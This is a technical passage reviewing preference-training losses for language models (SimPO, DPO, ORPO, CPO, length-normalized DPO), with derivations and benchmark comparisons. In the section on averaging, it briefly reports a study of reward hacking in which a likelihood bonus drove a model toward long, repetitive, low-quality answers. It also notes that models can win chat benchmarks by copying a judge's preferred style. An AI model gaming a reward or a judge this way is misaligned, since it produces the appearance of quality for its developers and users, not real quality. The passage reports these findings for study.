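Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to fix a mismatch between training and generation in DPO. DPO's implicit reward measures how far a response's likelihood has risen above the reference model's, but generation depends only on the likelihood itself. After DPO training, the rejected answer still had a higher average log probability in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. SimPO instead uses the average log probability as its reward.

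The margin $\gamma$ changes the Bradley-Terry model into

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma), \qquad r = \beta a.$$

Statisticians call a term like $\gamma$ a home advantage, because a visiting team must be better by $\gamma$ to have an even chance of winning. SimPO always puts the preferred response in the visiting team's position, so its reward must be higher by $\gamma$, which corresponds to a gap of $\gamma/\beta$ in average log probability.

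The gradient follows in two steps. Write $z = \beta(a_w - a_l) - \gamma$, so that the loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the gradient of $z$ with respect to the model's weights is $\beta(\nabla a_w - \nabla a_l)$. Multiplying them and writing out the averages gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-z) \left[ \frac{\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|} \right],$$

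where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Training moves the weights against the gradient, which raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ is the weight of the pair. It equals the probability that the margin-adjusted model gives to the wrong outcome, so the pairs that the model gets most wrong have the largest effect.

With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the averages of -0.9 and -1.1 give $z = 2 \times 0.2 - 0.5 = -0.1$. The loss is 0.744 and the weight is 0.525. The order is already right, but the lead of 0.2 is less than the required $\gamma/\beta = 0.25$. Without the margin, the weight would be 0.401.

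| Lead in average log probability | $z$ | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.2 (wrong order) | -0.9 | 1.241 | 0.711 |
| 0.2 | -0.1 | 0.744 | 0.525 |
| 0.25 (lead equals the margin) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.182 |

RRHF's hinge loss would give the misordered pair a weight of 1 and the other three a weight of 0. SimPO's weights change gradually, and it keeps widening the gap in pairs that have cleared the margin.

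SimPO's loss depends only on the difference between the averages. Averages of -2.9 and -3.1 give the same loss as -0.9 and -1.1, so the loss does nothing to keep the preferred response probable. CPO and ORPO include likelihood terms to do this. Meng and colleagues instead relied on a low learning rate, training data that covers many subjects and tasks, and language models' ability to learn from new data without forgetting what they already know. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers get worse.

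### Lists of more than two responses

RRHF ranks a whole list by adding up its pairs. The logistic loss extends to lists more directly, through the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. A judge picks the best response from the full list, then the best of those remaining, and so on. The chance of each pick is the exponential of that response's reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the responses still available. With average log probability as the score and the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss is

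$$L_{\text{list}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{\beta a_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n} e^{\beta a_j}}.$$

With two responses, this reduces to the SimPO loss without a margin.

In the RRHF example, an outside judge ranked three responses in the order A, B, C, and their average log probabilities were -1.2, -0.8 and -1.0. With $\beta = 2$, the model gives A a 21% chance of coming first and B a 60% chance of beating C. The judge's full ranking therefore has a probability of 12.7%, lower than the one in six expected from a random guess, and the list loss is 2.06. After RRHF's two updates, the averages were -0.9, -1.0 and -1.1, and the hinge loss was zero. The list loss is still 1.51, because the model gives the judge's ranking a probability of only 22%.

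Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this loss in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* to train small models from larger ones. The small model (the student) writes several answers to each prompt. The larger model (the teacher) scores each answer by combining the answer's average log probability under the teacher with the probability that the teacher picks it in a multiple-choice question. The student's training labels therefore come from the teacher's likelihoods rather than its own.

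Their results suggest that longer lists add little by themselves. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 student, the list loss reached a win rate of 46.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 44.9% for SimPO. With a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 student, both methods reached 32.7%. These are length-controlled win rates, which AlpacaEval 2 adjusts so that longer answers don't score higher just for their length.

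Gu and colleagues got better results with a different loss, which trained the student to match the probability that the teacher gave to every possible ranking. These probabilities convey how much better one answer is than another, as well as their order. This loss reached 49.6% with Gemma and 33.6% with Llama. The earlier SLiC experiments had found that exact scores added almost no benefit over the order alone, so the value of this extra information probably depends on how good the scores are. The number of rankings grows very fast, from 24 for four answers to 40,320 for eight, so Gu and colleagues split long lists into smaller batches.

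### The SimPO study

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods in the largest test of these losses up to that time. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two setups each. In the Base setup, they ran SFT themselves on a public conversation dataset, then used UltraFeedback's existing preference pairs. In the Instruct setup, they started from the developer's released chat version. That model generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, a small ranking model called PairRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preference pair.

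The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2. The last column gives results from repeating the Llama 3 Instruct experiment with labels from ArmoRM, a stronger reward model.

| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3 Instruct, stronger labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 37.9 |
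| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 26.9 | 33.9 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 28.5 | 38.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 40.3 | 48.2 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 44.7 | 53.7 |

SimPO also led in the Llama 3 Base setup, with 22.0% compared with 18.2% for DPO and 12.2% for ORPO. Its lead over DPO ranges from 3.8 to 6.4 points across the four original setups, while the standard deviation of the unadjusted win rates is between 1 and 1.5 points. The lead on this benchmark is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

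The choice of labels mattered more than the choice between DPO and SimPO. Switching from PairRM's labels to ArmoRM's raised DPO's score by 7.9 points, so DPO with the stronger labels beat SimPO with the weaker ones. With ArmoRM's labels, DPO and SimPO had the same unadjusted win rate, 47.5%, and SimPO led only after adjustment for length, because its answers were shorter. Meng and colleagues conclude that a strong starting model and good data reduce the differences between methods.

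Results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 mostly technical questions, were closer. With Llama 3 Instruct, SimPO scored 33.8% and DPO 32.6%, and their confidence intervals overlapped. CPO scored highest with Mistral Instruct, at 22.6% to SimPO's 21.0%, but its answers were about 50% longer and Arena-Hard didn't correct for length.

Meng and colleagues tuned every method, which many earlier comparisons had not done. They tried the same four learning rates for each method, then searched over its own settings. That second search was unequal, covering three values of $\beta$ for DPO and twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO. A method with more settings to try has more chances of a good result, especially if the researchers choose among the runs by benchmark score.

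On eight H100 processors, SimPO also took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per processor. The memory saving is smaller than the factor of two that Xu and colleagues attribute to removing the reference model, partly because that model is frozen and needs no gradients. DPO can match SimPO's memory use if developers run the reference model separately, which is possible because the training responses don't change.

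### How much margin to ask for

Meng and colleagues trained a series of models that differed only in the margin $\gamma$. They measured each model's ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response had the higher score, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2. As $\gamma$ increased, ranking accuracy kept rising, but the win rate rose at first and then fell.

A larger margin makes the model separate preferred from rejected responses more firmly, even on pairs it hasn't seen. However, it also lowers the average log probability of the preferred responses and makes those averages vary more. Beyond some point, raising the margin improves the model's ranking of other models' answers but worsens the answers it writes itself. RePO's hinge loss showed the same pattern. Developers therefore can't choose a margin by ranking accuracy alone, although it is much easier to measure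 than the quality of new answers.

The best margin also varied between setups. Dividing the selected $\gamma$ by $\beta$ gives the target gap in average log probability between the preferred and rejected responses. This gap was 0.8 for Mistral Base, 0.12 for Mistral Instruct, and between 0.3 and 0.56 for the Llama models. Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.7 points for Mistral Base but only 1.2 for Mistral Instruct. SimPO still outperformed DPO in both setups without a margin, so the margin explains only part of its advantage.

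Using the same margin for every pair is crude, since some preferred answers are much better than their rivals and others only slightly better. DPO's margin already varies, because its loss can be rearranged into a ranking loss on summed log probabilities in which each pair's margin is the reference model's log-probability gap between the two answers. This may be why Meng and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding a fixed $\gamma$ to DPO.

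### Does the order survive equal tuning?

Gorbatovski et al. (2026) ran the most careful test so far. They compared eight methods after the same SFT stage, searching at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. The original ORPO has no $\beta$, so they added one to scale its log odds. They didn't include CPO.

The study contradicts ORPO's main selling point, that SFT and preference alignment can be combined in one stage. With Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback, the original one-stage method reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then training on the ranking term alone raised this to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. Keeping the SFT term in the loss after a separate SFT stage gave only 13.4%. Ranking by odds works well, but combining it with SFT in one loss appears to reduce its performance. Tuning the new $\beta$ added another 3.5 points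 in a related experiment.

When every method used its best settings, no loss was consistently better than the others. ORPO was the best overall with Llama 3.1 8B. With Mistral 7B, SimPO scored highest on Arena-Hard, and IPO, a DPO variant with a squared loss, scored highest on AlpacaEval 2. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model won 91.6% of comparisons after training with SimPO, 91.2% with DPO and 90.2% with ORPO. The large gap that Meng and colleagues found between SimPO and ORPO had disappeared.

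One difference did remain, between pairwise and pointwise methods. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning their ranking losses depend on the gap between two scores. The other four methods in the study are pointwise, meaning they push the preferred score up and the rejected score down separately, regardless of the gap. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on both chat benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same overall pattern, but results with the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

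Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. Training with a pointwise loss can keep changing the overall level of the scores for a prompt even when their order is already right, whereas moving both scores by the same amount does not lower a pairwise loss. They found the same advantage for pairwise ranking when they used the score from AlphaPO, a later method that changes how the reward varies with likelihood. Their evidence therefore supports comparing responses directly, but gives little reason to prefer one way of computing the score.

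The reference model did seem to help in one situation, when the SFT stage used only 1% to 5% of its usual data. DPO and IPO then did better than the other methods, including SimPO and ORPO. With about 10%, all the methods reached at least 95% of their full performance. A reference model may thus be useful when SFT has been brief, although the study doesn't establish why.

Other comparisons disagree about SimPO and DPO:

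- *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) recommends SimPO as a starting point over DPO and length-normalized DPO, a version of DPO that divides each score by the response's length. SimPO's results varied less when the settings changed, and its answers were shorter.
- *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, tested the same three methods. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting model overall.
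- *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model and preference pairs written by two weaker models. SimPO raised the average over eleven benchmarks by 5.2 points from 57.2, about one point less than DPO.

The projects probably disagree partly because they measured different things. SimPO's clearest wins are on AlpacaEval 2, which was only one of the eleven benchmarks in the last comparison. The others covered mathematics, factual knowledge, programming and precise instruction-following. The three projects also used different data and searched different settings, and SimPO's result in *Tulu 3* may be due as much to a poor choice of margin as to a weakness of the loss.

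The evidence doesn't support a fixed ranking of SimPO, ORPO and DPO. SimPO is a reasonable choice when memory is limited and the goal is better chat answers, but developers who have already tuned DPO well probably won't gain much from switching. CPO's rank is less certain because it has had fewer independent tests.

### The limits of chat benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure whether one language model prefers another's answers. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the source of the comparison answers, so a model can gain by adopting the style that GPT-4 Turbo favors. The reordering that *LSC-DPO* found with a newer judge shows how much the judge's preferences matter. The length-controlled win rate removes the known bias toward longer answers, but not other preferences, such as one for headings and lists.

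MT-Bench, an older benchmark in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, hardly separates the methods. With Llama 3 Instruct, SimPO, DPO, CPO and ORPO all scored 8.0, and the other methods in the study scored between 7.9 and 8.3.

A model's chat win rate can also rise while its other abilities decline. SimPO raised Llama 3 Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 44.7%, the best result of the four methods compared here. But it lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 68.7% to 50.7%. Accuracy fell to 49.8% with DPO, but only to 67.4% with CPO and 64.6% with ORPO. Meng and colleagues attribute the smaller declines to the likelihood terms in CPO and ORPO. They also note that SimPO doesn't specifically address safety or honesty and that UltraFeedback is mainly about helpfulness.

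User votes provide a check on the model judges. Meng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model with SimPO and entered it in Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask questions and compare answers from two anonymous models. It moved from 36th place to 25th and ranked first among models under 10 billion parameters in September 2024. People evidently liked the changes, but the leaderboard had no DPO version of the same model, so the result doesn't show that SimPO was the better method.

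### Released models

All three groups released models trained with their own losses. Xu and colleagues released ALMA-R, a translation model with 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Hong and colleagues released two Mistral-ORPO models, and Meng and colleagues released several SimPO models, including the Gemma 2 model evaluated on Chatbot Arena. These research releases mainly let other people check the results.

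Tülu 3 is a better guide to what is useful in a larger project, because its developers were choosing a method for a complete training pipeline and had no loss of their own to promote. They adopted length-normalized DPO in the form Meng and colleagues described, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does, but keeps DPO's reference model.

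## Correcting the score for response length

SLiC-HF, CPO and DPO score responses by sums of log probabilities, while RRHF, ORPO and SimPO use averages. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one response has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and another has thirty tokens, each with a probability of 0.7. The first scores higher by the sum of natural log probabilities (−6.9 versus −10.7), but the second scores higher by the average (−0.36 versus −0.69).

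| Response | Summed log probability | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at 0.5 | -6.93 | -0.69 |
| 30 tokens at 0.7 | -10.70 | -0.36 |

If a model assigns probability 0.5 to each token of a 10-token response and 0.7 to each token of a 30-token response, the short response is about 43 times as likely as the long one because fewer probabilities below one are multiplied together. Regardless of which response is better, using summed log-probabilities as scores in the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance that a judge will pick the short one, compared with 42% using averages. The sums would be equal if the long response's token probabilities rose from 0.7 to about 0.79.

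### Models as synthetic annotators

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, measured this length bias using language models in place of human judges. They trained one model on the sentences of up to 20 tokens in a standard collection, another on those of 30 to 50 tokens, and a third on all those under 50. They then took sentences generated by the third model and calculated how often each model would choose a short sentence (20 tokens or fewer) over a long one (30 or more) if its likelihoods determined the choice.

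| Training sentences | Chooses short over long, summed score | Chooses short over long, averaged score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens | 100% | 100% |
| 30 to 50 tokens | 97.3% | 5.3% |
| All under 50 tokens | 99.3% | 36.2% |

The model trained only on long sentences almost never writes a short one, yet under the summed score it chooses the short sentence 97% of the time. There are far more possible long sentences than short ones, so even when nearly all the model's probability is on long sentences, each one gets very little. Dumoulin and colleagues argue that a human judge wouldn't prefer short text just because there are fewer possible short sentences, and note that real preference data leans slightly toward longer responses. Averaging the score over the length of the sentence makes the model's choices match what it writes.

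The bottom row shows that the average is also biased by length. The model trained on all lengths chooses the longer sentence 64% of the time, probably because later tokens have more context and are easier to predict.

### Why training on the sum produces long answers

Training on the summed score usually lengthens a model's answers, even though the score favors short responses. This is because external labels determine which response must score higher, while the sum determines only how much the model has to change to meet that requirement.

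If the labelers prefer the thirty-token response, its score starts 3.77 below the other's. With $\beta = 1$ and no margin, the logistic loss is 3.79 and the pair's weight is 0.98, close to the maximum. Training has to raise token probabilities throughout the long response to overcome the deficit. If the labelers prefer the ten-token response, it already leads by 3.77, so the loss and the weight are both about 0.02 and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. Pairs in which the longer response won therefore dominate training. Meng and colleagues warn that inflating the probabilities of long sequences this way can lead to degenerate text. Repetition is one easy way to raise them, since repeated text is very predictable.

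They tested this by removing the division by length from SimPO. The table below gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates for Arena-Hard, in percent. The last column shows how much longer or shorter the answers became without the division.

| Benchmark and setup | SimPO | SimPO with the summed score | DPO | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral Base | 21.5 | 11.9 | 15.1 | +26% |
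| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral Instruct | 32.1 | 19.1 | 26.8 | -6% |
| Arena-Hard, Mistral Base | 16.6 | 9.4 | 10.4 | +22% |
| Arena-Hard, Mistral Instruct | 21.0 | 16.3 | 16.3 | +26% |

Removing the division by length hurt performance more than removing the margin, and the outputs became long and repetitive. Longer outputs can't fully explain the drop, because the Mistral Instruct answers on AlpacaEval 2 became slightly shorter and their score still fell by 13 points. CPO, which also ranks by the summed log-likelihood, produced the longest AlpacaEval 2 answers of any method in three of the study's four setups, even with its likelihood term.

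The scores on the training pairs fit this account. SimPO gave the preferred response a higher average log probability than the rejected one, regardless of their difference in length. The model trained on summed log probability gave the preferred response a lower average when that response was shorter, as one would expect if the model had learned little from those pairs.

Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log probability on held-out data. A value of 1 would mean that longer responses always had higher averages. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for normal SimPO, which was close to the SFT model's correlation before preference training. But these correlations don't predict how long a model's own answers will be. In the Mistral Base setup, DPO's AlpacaEval 2 answers were about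 a fifth shorter than SimPO's, even though DPO had the higher correlation.

Newer models show a similar but less uniform effect. *AMoPO* (2025) describes a method that trains for several objectives at once without a reference model. Removing its length normalization lowered the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 58.5% to 40.5% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, and from 63.9% to 50.3% with the 14-billion-parameter one. On Arena-Hard, the drops were only 2.4 and 1.4 points.

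### What averaging costs

Dividing a response's score by its length also divides the weight that training gives each token. If two pairs are weighted equally, a token in a 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. If labelers reject a long answer because of one false sentence, training corrects that sentence only weakly.

Researchers have studied this effect more closely in reinforcement learning for reasoning. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each problem, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. It averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, which has the same effect on individual tokens as averaging the score. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this favors short correct answers and long wrong ones, because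 a long wrong answer spreads its penalty over more tokens. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen 3 model trained with GRPO wrote longer answers when it was wrong, although harder problems may explain part of the difference.

The effect may be modest in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same argument about token weights but finds that correct and incorrect answers roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias has little effect on training. The bias matters more in GSPO, a related method that uses the likelihood of the whole response.

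Averaging also rewards predictable filler. If the ten-token response gains ten filler tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, its sum falls from -6.93 to -7.44, but its average rises from -0.69 to -0.37. The padded response now scores almost as well as the thirty-token one.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning on instructions that a program could check. Responses that passed the check earned a bonus that increased with their average log probability under the reference model.

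| Measure | Before training | After training with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability under the reference model | -1.50 | -0.68 |
| Response quality score | 3.98 | 1.91 |
| Average length in tokens | 485 | 1,677 |
| Share of two-token sequences that are distinct | 71% | 18% |

Ranking with outside labels carries less of this risk. Filler lowers a ranking loss only if it helps separate preferred responses from rejected ones, and the labels determine which responses are preferred. However, SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four setups, so averaging the score over length doesn't guarantee short answers.

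Averaging also removes a limit on the scores. The likelihoods of all possible responses to a prompt must add up to one, so raising one means lowering others. The per-token probabilities behind the averages don't have to add up to one. For example, if two ten-token responses each have a likelihood of 0.5, no probability is left for any other response, but each has a typical per-token probability of 0.93.

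A response's average log-likelihood per token doesn't show how often the model will produce it. SimPO uses this average to match training to generation. But Meng and colleagues generated their AlpacaEval 2 answers by random sampling, and their Arena-Hard answers by taking the most probable token at each step. Neither procedure searches for the response with the highest average, so training and generation match less closely than Meng and colleagues suggest.

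Dumoulin and colleagues prove that averaging can still recover a judge's underlying distribution over responses exactly if the judge's choices also follow the averaged rule. Whether human choices follow that rule is an empirical question.

### Length-normalized DPO

A raw sum of log probabilities penalizes long responses, but DPO's score, which subtracts the reference model's log probabilities, can reward them. Before training, the score is zero for every response because the trained model and the reference model are identical. If training then raises every token's log probability by 0.01 above the reference model's, a 100-token response gains 1 point and a 400-token response gains 4. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) gives this effect as a reason why DPO often favors needlessly long responses.

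Length-normalized DPO replaces the sums with averages:

$$L_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[(a_w - a_w^{\text{ref}}) - (a_l - a_l^{\text{ref}})]\big).$$

Both responses in the example now gain 0.01 before multiplication by $\beta$. Developers use a much larger $\beta$ to compensate for the smaller scores. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) sets it to 5, as does *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) for seven of its eight models. For ordinary DPO, Meng and colleagues searched between 0.01 and 0.1. Dividing 5 by the length of a 500-token response gives 0.01 per token, which is the bottom of that range.

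Studies comparing the two versions have found both gains and losses. *FuseChat-3.0* (2025) tested them while using preference training to combine the strengths of different models, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports scores for three models on the first version of AlpacaEval.

| Source | Model | Measure | DPO | Length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral Base | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 21.0 |
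| Meng and colleagues | Mistral Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.8 | 21.7 |
| *FuseChat-3.0* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Overall benchmark score | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 1 | 94.66 | 93.03 |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 1 | 91.67 | 91.25 |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | OLMo 7B | AlpacaEval 1 | 79.63 | 78.43 |

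The training data may explain why length normalization helped DPO on Mistral Base but hurt it on Mistral Instruct. Meng and colleagues report a strong length bias in the Mistral Base pairs, while preferred and rejected responses in the Mistral Instruct pairs had similar lengths, which left little bias to correct. On Mistral Base, normalization brought DPO within half a point of SimPO's 21.5, so most of SimPO's advantage there probably came from averaging over response length.

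The gains in *FuseChat-3.0* were largest in mathematics and coding. The small losses on AlpacaEval 1 are harder to interpret because those win rates aren't adjusted for length, so a method can lose points just by writing shorter answers.

A poor choice of $\beta$ can also make length normalization look worse than it is. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding normalization to a DPO variant that weights tokens unequally significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper notes that normalization effectively reduces $\beta$, which may explain some of the decline.

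In the equal-tuning study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, methods that divide by length had no consistent advantage. With Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO and ORPO, which divide by length, scored 21.5% and 20.9% on Arena-Hard. DPO and IPO, which don't, scored 19.0% and 19.1%, but the confidence intervals extended about two points each way. Length normalization therefore seems essential for SimPO's raw likelihood score but optional for a well-tuned method with a reference model.

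### Explicit length penalties

A developer can also correct for length without dividing by it. R-DPO, a regularized version of DPO, adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the score difference inside the logistic function. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a preferred response that is 20 tokens longer than its rival adds 1 to the difference. The loss attributes that part of the preference to length, so the model's likelihood only has to account for the rest. If the preferred response is shorter, the extra term is negative and the model needs a larger score difference to reach the same loss. Unlike division, this method doesn't scale down the gradient from each token of a long response, but $\alpha$ needs tuning.

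In the SimPO study's four original setups, R-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 1% to 10% shorter than DPO's. R-DPO's length-controlled win rate ranged from 0.6 points below DPO's to 2.3 points above.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead reduces the influence of length on each response's likelihood. The paper tested the correction on the preferred response, the rejected response and both, and concluded that both need it. A long preferred response trains the model to write redundant text. When the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly lowers that response's likelihood, and the correction shifts some of the training toward learning the shorter preferred response.

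A more recent comparison shows that the right amount of correction is hard to choose. *BA-DPO* (2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, to train models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. DPO made their answers 96 and 68 tokens longer, respectively. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the increase but overcorrected, so that the models favored the shorter response on held-out pairs. SamPO, another length correction for DPO, produced longer answers than DPO did.

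BA-DPO estimates the strength of the length bias during training. Its estimates were between 0.69 and 0.81, compared with 0.99 from a calculation that treats every win by a longer response as bias. The lower estimates allow for cases in which the longer response was better, but there is no known correct value to check them against. The model judge's scores can't confirm them either, because with the larger model the judge ranked the methods in order of response length. BA-DPO's score of 6.1 against DPO's 6.5 could therefore reflect worse responses or just shorter ones.

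## Why a log probability can stand for a reward, and what a reference model changes

All of the losses so far use a log probability in place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry model. One justification treats preference training as estimating a probability distribution. Another starts from reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied output. A small change to this second argument produces DPO's score, so it also helps show what a reference model adds. Both arguments are exact only under assumptions that real preference data don't meet.

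### Estimating the annotator's distribution

Dumoulin and colleagues begin with the annotator, the person or system that compares responses. They suppose that the annotator's choices follow a hidden probability distribution $p^*$ over responses. Leaving out the prompt, the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_1) + p^*(y_2)}.$$

Psychologists call this the Luce choice rule. It is the Bradley-Terry model with the hidden strengths scaled to add up to one.

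Their theorem assumes that every possible pair of responses has some chance of reaching the annotator, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that training finds the lowest possible loss. Under these conditions, a reward model trained with the logistic loss satisfies $e^{r(y)} \propto p^*(y)$. The loss is lowest when the predicted choice probabilities equal the annotator's for every pair. The logistic function never gives the same output for two different inputs, so the reward differences must equal the differences in $\log p^*$. The reward is therefore $\log p^*$ plus a constant.

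If the reward is $\log \pi(y)$, even that constant disappears. $\pi$ is a fixed multiple of $p^*$, and both must sum to one, so the multiple is one and $\pi = p^*$. Fitting the comparisons therefore produces the finished language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The result extends to other choice rules. Suppose the annotator's choices depend on the difference between two scores of the form

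$$\Omega(y) = f(y) \log p^*(y) + g(y), \qquad f(y) > 0,$$

and the model's predictions use the same $f$ and $g$ with $\pi$ in place of $p^*$. The lowest loss again gives $\pi = p^*$. The Luce rule has $f = 1$ and $g = 0$, and averaging over length has $f = 1/|y|$ and $g = 0$. What matters is that the annotator and the model follow the same rule.

The theorem requires the logistic loss, so it doesn't cover several of the methods described earlier. If annotators favor one response in a pair more often than the other, SLiC-HF's average hinge loss is lowest when the favored response leads by exactly the margin, whether 60% or 95% of annotators favor it. Training with this loss therefore recovers the order of the responses but not the strength of the preference. SimPO's margin also breaks the match between scores and preference probabilities. If two responses have equal scores and $\gamma = 0.5$,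 the formula gives each a 0.38 chance of being preferred, and these add up to only 0.76. The likelihood terms in CPO and ORPO also move the loss's minimum.

### Why an entropy bonus makes likelihood a reward

The reinforcement learning argument starts with an ordinary reward $r(x, y)$ and asks which policy does best if it also earns a bonus for entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and equals the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. The objective is

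$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y) - \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. To solve it, define the distribution

$$p_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\alpha}\right).$$

Taking logarithms gives $r = \alpha \log p_r + \alpha \log Z$. When we substitute this into the objective, it becomes $\alpha \log Z(x)$ minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $p_r$. The policy can't change $Z$, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy $\pi^*$ is therefore $p_r$, and its reward is

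$$r(x, y) = \alpha \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses in a preference pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The result is a logistic ranking loss on log probabilities.

This reward rises with likelihood, even though the entropy bonus is smaller for likely responses, because the formula describes the policy after optimization. The table shows three responses with $\alpha = 1$.

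| Response | Reward | Best policy's probability | Bonus, $-\log \pi$ | Reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.79 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

At the optimum, reward plus bonus is the same for every response. If one response had a higher total, the policy could improve by moving probability toward it, which would shrink its bonus. A has 60% of the probability and therefore the smallest bonus, so it must have the highest reward for its total to equal the others. This is why we can read the reward from the likelihood. Without the bonus, the best policy would always write A, and its probabilities wouldn't show whether B is better than C.

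Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), two of whom had earlier worked on BRIO, published this derivation for preference training in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) used it in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* to give SimPO a theoretical basis, under the heading "SimPO is the Maximum Entropy RL". The heading overstates the result, because the derivation gives CPO's ranking term, which uses summed log probabilities and has no margin. Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that SimPO's length averaging and margin are practical additions to it.

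SimPO's length-averaged score, unlike its margin, can nearly be derived from the entropy-regularized objective. If we divide the entropy bonus by response length and set the objective's derivative to zero, the reward is $(\beta/|y|)(\log \pi^* + 1)$ plus a constant. This matches SimPO's score except for the small term $\beta/|y|$. With $\beta = 2$ and responses of 100 and 200 tokens, that term changes the difference in reward by only 0.01.

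### The DPO reward

DPO comes from the same calculation with the KL penalty of standard RLHF in place of the entropy bonus. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

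$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

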